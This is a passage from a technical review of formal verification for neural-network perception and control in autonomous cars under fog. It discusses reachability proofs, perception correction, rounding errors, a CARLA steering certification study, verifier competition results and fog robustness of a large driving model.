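The comparison is somewhat unfair to the GANs. In colour, the world model received the correct height of the sun for each image, while the researchers left the GAN's random inputs at their middle values. The GANs had also learned from different, unpublished images. An error of 0.118 is still large, since the whole difference between the dark car and the road was 0.18 in the haze example with ε = 0.4.

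For the proof, Akinwande and colleagues divided distances and speeds into 10,000 cells of 0.6 m by 0.3 m/s. They first simulated thousands of random starts in each cell and counted the whole cell as falsified if they confirmed even one collision. For the remaining cells, they computed boxes enclosing the states reachable at each step, and split the cells where the boxes were too large. They also worked backwards from the collision to find the states that could lead to it. A cell is safe if the forward box at some step contains none of these states. This backward analysis provided most of the proofs.

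| Image model and verifier | Verified | Falsified | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey GAN, earlier verifier | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grey GAN, new procedure | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour world model, new procedure | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

All but three of the unresolved colour cells were still waiting for analysis. The researchers estimate that the full colour case would take about 3,600 GPU-hours.

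In most of the more than 3,000 falsified cells, no controller could stop the car in time. With full braking it slows at 7.93 m/s², so it needs almost 57 metres to stop from 30 m/s. Such cells make up about 32 per cent of the grid. In another 39 per cent, the car stops in time without braking, because it still slows at 2.53 m/s². The networks therefore make a difference in only about 30 per cent of the grid. The grey result is strong because it covers nearly all of that part, while the colour result leaves much of it open.

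None of this covers fog. Akinwande and colleagues list weather among the conditions that a camera model should represent, but they trained theirs to represent only the height of the sun. Fog density could become another input, and CARLA can supply the training images. It is unclear whether rescaling whole channels could reproduce fog that thickens with distance, though it might if some channels come to represent the distant parts of the scene.

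Their proof allows the sun to jump to any height from one image to the next. This is harmless because the proof just covers more cases than it has to. Allowing fog density to jump in the same way could make a proof fail, since a network may cope with steady fog but not with fog whose density changes arbitrarily 20 times a second.

The colour result also depends on a simplified perception network. The original network uses attention, which current verifiers handle poorly. In 10 GPU-hours, the procedure verified 120 cells with the simpler network and 10 with a network of the original size, although the larger network's distance estimates were more than twice as accurate. A proof about the image model also does not guarantee anything about a real camera, because no proven bound connects the two.

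### Braking for the worst distance that fits the image

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) assumes that fog will cause errors in the perception network and corrects for them while the car drives. The program calculates which true states could have produced the current reading and passes the riskiest one to the controller. If the network reports 40 metres and the true distance could be 30 to 45, the car acts as if it were 30. At 20 m/s, this raises the necessary brake output from 0.63 to 0.83.

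The set of possible states comes from a small network trained on about 5,000 pairs of readings and true states from CARLA, recorded in 20 kinds of weather. Miao and colleagues prove that the car stays safe if this set always contains the true state. On test data, the set contained the true state in 91.2 per cent of cases.

They tested the correction on a cruise controller that also steers, using three tracks, three steering methods and six kinds of weather, one clear and five with varying amounts of fog and rain. With perfect information, the car was safe in all 54 combinations. With the perception networks, it was safe only in the nine clear ones, and in the other 45 it left the lane or hit the vehicle ahead. The correction made the car safe in 33 of these 45 and lengthened the drives by 2.8 per cent on average.

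The car usually avoided failure even though about one set in eleven missed the true state, which is consistent with the calculation for single weak frames. Miao and colleagues attribute the remaining 12 failures to such misses. Their results suggest that steering also mattered, since nine of the 12 occurred with one steering method and none with another, on the same tracks and in the same weather. All three steering methods used the same speed controller, so the experiment provides little evidence about braking alone. The car also had a depth camera, which makes it a more favourable case than a car that must estimate distance from an ordinary image.

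### Rounding errors and sensor errors

The envelope proofs treat distances, speeds and commands as exact real numbers, so rounding in the car's computer can invalidate them too. In *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025) describe a robot that can only move towards a wall. It is safe as long as its speed is never high enough to take it past the wall before the next command. But once it is touching the wall, any rounding error that makes the speed slightly positive causes a collision. Stopping earlier doesn't help, because rounding errors can move the robot forward again at every step. A robot that can also reverse doesn't have this problem.

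The cruise-control envelope from the 2024 work had a similar flaw. It relied on the car braking at exactly its maximum rate, so any error in that command invalidated the guarantee. Teuber and colleagues revised the envelope, proved it safe for errors of up to 1.0 in the commanded acceleration, and verified the existing network again, which took 9.3 minutes, up from 2. Another program then produced a version of the network for hardware that stores numbers with a fixed number of digits, with a guarantee that the network's rounding errors stay within that limit.

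The calculation also works when the sensor reading has errors. In the robot example, the proof still holds if the measured distance and the commanded speed are each off by up to 0.25. For a camera-based car, the sensor error could be a margin that a solver has proved for the perception network in fog. That proof would have to hold for every image the camera could capture on the way to the obstacle, but so far the fog formulas cover one photograph at a time.

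## Fog driven and verified in simulation, 2026

In September 2026, Ghalan and colleagues had four networks drive laps of two roads in the CARLA simulator, in clear air and in fog. They then calculated how far fog could change the steering at positions along the whole route, rather than in single photographs. The study concerns steering, not braking, and uses bound propagation instead of an SMT solver. A solver could still use its description of fog unchanged in a query about braking, and the calculations can be checked against what the car did on the laps.

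### Four networks on two roads

One route is a highway loop, which the networks drove in both directions. The other is a 2.3 km lap of an arterial road (a main city road), which has tighter bends. Each network receives the image from one front camera and outputs a steering angle. A separate controller keeps the car at 8.9 m/s (32 km/h), so the networks never have to brake.

The researchers trained two networks for each road, one on clear images only and the other on clear images plus images in fog, at night and in low sun. Both learned to imitate a larger "teacher" network, which had learned from a program that knows the route. Whenever a network strayed during training, the program supplied the correct steering for that position as a new example.

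| Road | Trained on clear images only | Trained on all four conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | 5,152 ReLUs | 15,456 ReLUs |
| Arterial road | 50,944 ReLUs | 101,888 ReLUs |

All four networks have the same five layers and differ only in width and image size. Extra depth made the bounds 2.3 to 3.7 times as wide at an equal number of ReLUs, so the researchers made the networks wider instead. The largest network is almost as big as its teacher, which has about 107,000 ReLUs.

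### A straight line between two renders

At each position on the route, CARLA renders the road twice from exactly the same viewpoint, once in clear air and once in fog. If x is a pixel's value in the clear image and x_fog its value in the foggy one, the verifier covers every image of the form

x′ = x + ε(x_fog − x), with 0 ≤ ε ≤ 1.

This is DeepCert's haze formula with a separate target for each pixel instead of the single colour C. The fog strength ε is still the only unknown, and the constraint is still linear.

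Such pairs are hard to get from real photographs. The ACDC dataset matches each bad-weather photograph with a clear one of the same place, but the two come from separate drives, so the viewpoint and the scene differ as well as the weather. Rain did not work even in the simulator, because CARLA renders it with randomness that changes from moment to moment.

For each position, the verifier, CROWN, splits the fog range into 16 pieces, bounds the steering in each and keeps the worst result. With only four pieces, the bound for one test was 1.07 times the permitted error. A version of CROWN that also adjusts the slopes of its linear bounds took far longer and improved the results very little.

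### From lane width to steering error

The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car 2.16 metres, which leaves 0.67 metres on either side. A constant steering error δ turns the car further and further from the lane's direction, so its distance from the centre grows with the square of the time:

y = v²T²δ / (2L).

Here v is the speed, L is the distance between the axles (3.0 metres) and T is how long the error lasts. With T = 1.85 seconds, the car uses up its 0.67 metres when δ is 0.84 degrees, so the tolerance is 0.84 degrees. The tolerance is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. At 20 m/s it would be 0.17 degrees, so the low speed makes these networks much easier to certify.

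Ghalan and colleagues chose T to match the steering error at which cars began to leave the lane on the highway, and kept the same value for the arterial road.

A wrong steering angle in one image hardly moves the car, and an error to the left can cancel an earlier one to the right. The researchers therefore average the change in steering over all positions on the lap. A network gets a certificate if this average provably stays within the tolerance, whatever the fog strength at each position. They had first judged each network by its worst image, but that test rejected networks that drove well.

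### Results on the highway and the arterial road

The researchers drove three laps for each network and condition, always with the fog, darkness or low sun at full strength. The table lists the car's greatest distance from the lane's centre, for which the limit is 0.67 metres. It omits clear air because the change in steering there is zero by definition, so a certificate would mean nothing.

| Network | Fog | Night | Low sun |
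|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear images only | In lane (0.40 m), certificate | Left lane, no certificate | Left lane, no certificate |
| Highway, all conditions | In lane (0.11 m), certificate | In lane (0.26 m), certificate | In lane (0.16 m), certificate |
| Arterial, clear images only | Left lane, no certificate | Left lane, no certificate | Left lane, no certificate |
| Arterial, all conditions | In lane (0.59 m), no certificate | In lane (0.30 m), no certificate | In lane (0.67 m), certificate |

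The verifier's verdicts match the laps in all six highway cases, partly because the researchers chose T on this road, but the choice did not have to be precise. The highway verdicts stay the same across a range of T whose largest value is 1.7 times its smallest, and the tolerance changes almost threefold across that range.

On the arterial road, the two disagree in fog and at night for the network that had trained on those conditions. Fog was hard for every network on this road, and even the teacher strayed by up to 0.51 metres. The researchers trained 16 more networks for all four conditions, using two widths and eight random seeds. None passed a stricter driving test in a total of 83 laps, and every network that reached the fog stage failed there. The network in the table only had to meet the looser limit of 0.67 metres, so a network from another training run might not drive as well.

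Ghalan and colleagues attribute the difference to the roads. The arterial road is straighter overall, but its tightest bends have a radius of 22 to 27 metres, compared with 45 to 63 metres on the highway. They ruled out network size, image resolution and an unlucky seed as causes, but with only two roads they cannot show that the bends cause the difference.

### The failure at a fog strength of 0.41

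Like the toy braking network, the arterial network trained only on clear images does worst in the middle of the fog range. Its average steering error is 0.69 times the tolerance at full fog, so a check of the rendered full-fog image alone would have passed it, but the error is 1.01 times the tolerance at a fog strength of 0.41. The pattern is stronger in low sun, where the error is 0.37 times the tolerance at full strength and 1.87 times at a strength of 0.60.

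The car left its lane on every lap in both conditions. The failures at intermediate strengths can't explain this, contrary to what Ghalan and colleagues say, because all the laps took place at full strength, where the calculated error was within the tolerance. The calculation wrongly predicted a safe drive in the fog that the car actually met. The verifier correctly withheld the certificate, but it did so because of a failure on images that never appeared during the laps.

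Averaging over the lap may explain the wrong prediction. The tolerance is for an error that lasts 1.85 seconds, but the average covers 133 positions over about three and a half minutes. Suppose the steering is wrong by five times the tolerance at ten positions in a row and correct everywhere else. The average error is 5 × 10/133, or 0.38 times the tolerance, yet without a correction the car would leave its lane in under a second. An average over about two seconds would match the derivation better, but the positions are 1.6 seconds apart, so the researchers would need many more positions.

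The verifier measures how far fog moves the network's steering from its steering in clear air. The tolerance assumes that the car starts in the middle of the lane, but this car already strayed by up to 0.42 metres in clear air. An error of 0.69 times the tolerance could add another 0.46 metres, enough in total to take the car out of the lane. For low sun, the total is almost exactly at the limit.

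The result at 0.41 is also too close to the tolerance to be conclusive, since it would be within it if T were 1.84 seconds instead of 1.85. Nobody has driven the car at that fog strength, although Ghalan and colleagues plan to test such predictions. So far, the study shows that a check at full fog can miss larger steering errors at lower strengths, but not that those errors would take the car out of its lane.

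### Fog that changes every 14 metres

The arterial network trained on all conditions stayed in its lane in fog but received no certificate. These results can both be right because the fog is equally strong everywhere on a lap, while the certificate has to hold even if the fog's strength changes freely between consecutive positions, which are about 14 metres apart.

For example, a road might have just two positions. Fog moves the steering by 1.5 times the tolerance at the first position only if its strength is 0.3, and at the second only if its strength is 0.8. In uniform fog, at most one of these errors can occur, so the average error is at most 0.75 times the tolerance. If the strength can change along the road, both can occur, and the average can reach 1.5 times the tolerance.

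For the real network, no uniform fog exceeded the tolerance, but one sequence of changing strengths reached 1.179 times the tolerance, and another, at night, reached 1.210 times. Both values come from running the network on images generated with specific fog strengths at each position, not from loose bounds, so no sound verifier could have certified the network as within tolerance in either case.

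Ten strengths at each of 133 positions give 10¹³³ possible sequences, which Ghalan and colleagues stress are too many for anyone to drive or sample in full. The worst sequence can be found by running the network on only 1,330 images, ten for each position, because each position contributes separately to the average. Combining the worst strength at each position gives the worst sequence. The proof also covers the strengths between those ten.

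Real fog varies along a road, but it isn't set to the most harmful strength every 14 metres. A more realistic query would limit the change in strength between neighbouring positions, for instance to 0.1. This takes two linear inequalities per pair of positions, which an SMT solver or a mixed-integer program can handle. The result would lie between the results for uniform and freely changing fog, and it might be enough for a certificate.

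### Fog from a formula and fog from a renderer

Ghalan and colleagues first tried Koschmieder's law, the scattering formula behind much synthetic fog. It matched CARLA's foggy images fairly well, reproducing about 85 per cent of the variation in pixel values in the road area (R² = 0.848). They dropped it because the network reacted far more strongly to the formula's images than to the rendered ones. Formulas for night had the same problem.

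This undermines the usual reason for trusting a fog formula, namely that its images look right. A network multiplies pixel differences by its weights, so a small error can have a large effect if it falls on a lane marking or the edge of a car. For braking, the mistake can go either way:

- If the formula makes the network brake less than rendered fog does, the solver may return counterexamples that would not occur in rendered fog, and retraining on them corrects a fault that does not matter.
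- If the formula makes it brake more, the solver may return UNSAT although the car brakes too little in rendered fog.

The proof holds only for the formula's images. An engineer can check how well it transfers to rendered fog by running the network on pairs of formula and rendered images from the same positions. If the brake output is up to 0.05 higher on the formula images, the engineer can raise the threshold τ by 0.05 before verifying. Because that margin comes from samples, the conclusion about rendered fog is not proven.

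Ghalan and colleagues do not report how much more strongly the network reacted, and CARLA's fog is itself a game engine's approximation. The comparison shows that a network can treat two kinds of artificial fog differently, but not which kind is closer to real fog. *FogDrive* (2026), a new collection of about 660 CARLA scenes in clear air and three densities of fog, still uses a formula, Koschmieder's law, for the fog in its camera images.

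The blend between two renders has a similar weakness. CARLA renders only the two ends, and it would not produce the mixture at ε = 0.41 at any fog setting. Like any blend of a clear and a foggy image, this mixture also puts somewhat too much haze on near objects. The failure at 0.41 therefore needs a second check with a render at a lower fog density before anyone drives the car.

More renders would reduce the error. With one extra image at a visibility of 200 metres, the verifier can blend from clear air to that image, then from that image to the thick fog. In the earlier example with a visibility of 100 metres, the fog strength at 10 metres would fall from 0.13 to 0.10, close to the true value of 0.09. Each blend is still linear with one unknown, so the extra image adds only one query.

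### What carries over to braking

For a braking network, the query at each position is the haze query with the foggy render in place of the fixed colour. An SMT solver could then settle any query that CROWN's bounds leave open.

When ε is the only unknown, an exact answer may not require a solver. As ε rises, the output of a ReLU network follows straight segments, with a bend wherever a ReLU switches on or off. The lowest output must be at a bend or at an end of the range, so a program can find it by calculating each bend in turn. This could be slow if a network has many bends.

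Averaging suits braking better than steering if the average covers a single stop rather than a whole lap. Whether a car stops in time depends on its average deceleration over the remaining distance, regardless of where it brakes hardest. An engineer could prove a lower bound on the network's brake output at evenly spaced distances from a stopped car, then compare the average of these bounds with τ. If the network receives only the image, the bounds hold at any speed. The proof would still have to cover the positions between those distances and the delay before the brakes act.

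### SMT solvers in the 2026 competition

Ghalan and colleagues chose bound propagation, which is consistent with the results of the field's annual competition. In 2026, 13 tools attempted 3,373 queries in the main track, and the highest possible score was 2,400. The table lists the top four tools and a deliberately simple one, with figures from Ladner and colleagues.

| Tool | Main method | Score | Queries solved | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
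|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Linear bounds with branch and bound | 2,344 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | Several kinds of bounds with branch and bound | 2,279 | 3,108 | None |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes with branch and bound | 1,814 | 2,679 | None |
| NeuralSAT | SMT-style search with bounds | 1,726 | 2,637 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | Gradient search, then linear bounds without splitting | 665 | 1,551 | 14 |

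NeuralSAT is the entrant closest to an SMT solver. One part chooses which ReLUs are active and learns from dead ends, as solvers like Z3 do, and another uses bounds to check whether the choices are compatible. It solved 78 per cent of the queries, compared with 94 per cent for α,β-CROWN. NeuralSAT also made 94 errors, which are more worrying than its lower solve rate for anyone who needs a proof. However, that count includes correct answers that lacked a valid counterexample as well as wrong answers, so the number of false proofs is unclear. Marabou, the best-known SMT-based tool, did not take part, so it is not known how it would compare.

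Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. It had no recorded wrong answers in the competition, but that is not evidence about its answers to other queries. A separately checkable proof of each UNSAT result would be more convincing, and Ladner and colleagues name such proofs as a long-term goal.

SuperSimple solved 46 per cent of the queries by searching for counterexamples and calculating bounds. For a fog query, it makes sense to try these methods first and keep an exact solver for the cases they don't solve.

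The networks in the competition ranged from about 100 weights to 138 million, but size alone is a poor measure of difficulty. The largest is VGG16, an image classifier, and some of its queries change only a single pixel. One set of queries closer to driving uses networks with up to 68 million weights. These networks generate a camera image of a vehicle at a given distance ahead, then estimate that distance from the image. The verifier has to show that the estimate is close to the true value. Each of these networks has only five free inputs, and a fog query with one unknown strength has even fewer.

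In 2026, the organisers also began requiring counterexamples to meet every constraint exactly. In earlier years, an input slightly outside the allowed region could still count, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. In a fog query with a range of 0 to 0.6, a counterexample at 0.60001 would no longer count.

### Reusing what a solver has learned

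An SMT-style search can save work on repeated fog queries by recording conflicts, which are combinations of ReLU states that led to a dead end. In the toy braking network, for example, the two neurons can never both be inactive, so a solver that has recorded this conflict does not have to try that combination again.

Solvers normally discard their conflicts after each query. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) extends Marabou to keep them for later queries and proves when reusing them is safe. A conflict remains valid if the new query is about the same network and is at least as narrow, because a combination that is impossible for a range of inputs is also impossible for any part of it. Conflicts from a fog range of 0 to 1 therefore apply to 0 to 0.5, but conflicts from 0 to 0.5 do not necessarily apply to 0 to 1. Conflicts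 also remain valid if the engineer lowers τ, since every output below the new threshold is also below the old one.

| Task | Average time without reuse | Average time with reuse | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the largest harmless pixel change | 315.6 s | 233.5 s | 1.35 times |
| Splitting the input range after a timeout | 84.1 s | 43.9 s | 1.92 times |

Searching for the largest harmless change is the same kind of task as DeepCert's search for a haze threshold. With reuse, Marabou completed this search within the time limit for 185 of 1,000 handwritten digits, up from 160, but still did not finish for the other 815.

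The 491 queries behind the second row come from counterexample-guided training of a network for spacecraft docking, but the solver saves time only within each round of training. Retraining changes the weights, which may make a previously impossible combination of ReLU states possible, so the solver has to discard its conflicts. Elsaleh and colleagues mention other methods that carry successful case splits from one version of a network to the next. Those splits only suggest where to begin, so outdated ones can't make a proof wrong.

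### A driving model with ten billion parameters

Recent driving models are far larger than any of these networks. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), both at NVIDIA, tested Alpamayo R1, which has 10 billion parameters, about 70 times as many as VGG16. From camera images and the car's recent motion, it produces a short written explanation and a path of 64 points covering the next 6.4 seconds. They ran it on 1,996 recorded driving scenes and added fog with a scattering formula. The comparison row with slight camera noise helps readers judge how large the fog's effects are.

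| Condition | Average error of the path | Explanation changed | Path moved by more than 5 m (combined over 64 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 2.00 m | – | – |
| Slight camera noise | 2.01 m | 18.1% | 18.8% |
| Light fog (visibility about 500 m) | 2.06 m | 16.9% | 18.1% |
| Heavy fog (visibility about 100 m) | 2.09 m | 33.8% | 47.3% |

Heavy fog added only 9 centimetres to the average error but changed a third of the explanations and moved almost half the paths by more than 5 metres. Priyadershi and Frtunikj describe deviations of this size as enough to cross several lanes. This overstates them, because the 5 metres is the square root of the sum of the squared shifts at all 64 points. If every point shifted equally, each would move 5/√64, or about 0.63 metres. That is still close to the 0.67 metres between the car and the edge of its lane in the steering study, but part of the shift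 may be along the road, which would mean a different speed.

Light fog affected the explanations and paths no more than slight camera noise did, so much of its effect may come from the model being generally sensitive to small changes in the image. Heavy fog clearly had a larger effect. The test was open-loop, meaning the model never drove, so the figures do not measure how often fog would have caused a crash. The fog also came from a formula, and the model might react differently to real fog.

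A changed explanation could serve as a warning. In heavy fog, the explanation changed in 60 per cent of the scenes where the path moved by more than 5 metres, and in 10 per cent of the others. But detecting the change requires a clear version of the same scene, which a car in fog does not have.

Models like Alpamayo R1 are hard to verify for reasons beyond their number of parameters. Alpamayo R1 generates its explanation one piece of text at a time and picks each piece partly at random, so a proof would have to cover all these choices or fix them in advance. Even testing is slow, at 8 to 15 seconds per scene on a data-centre processor. The model would need three to six hours to process the 1,330 images used to find the worst fog sequence for a steering network over one lap of one road.
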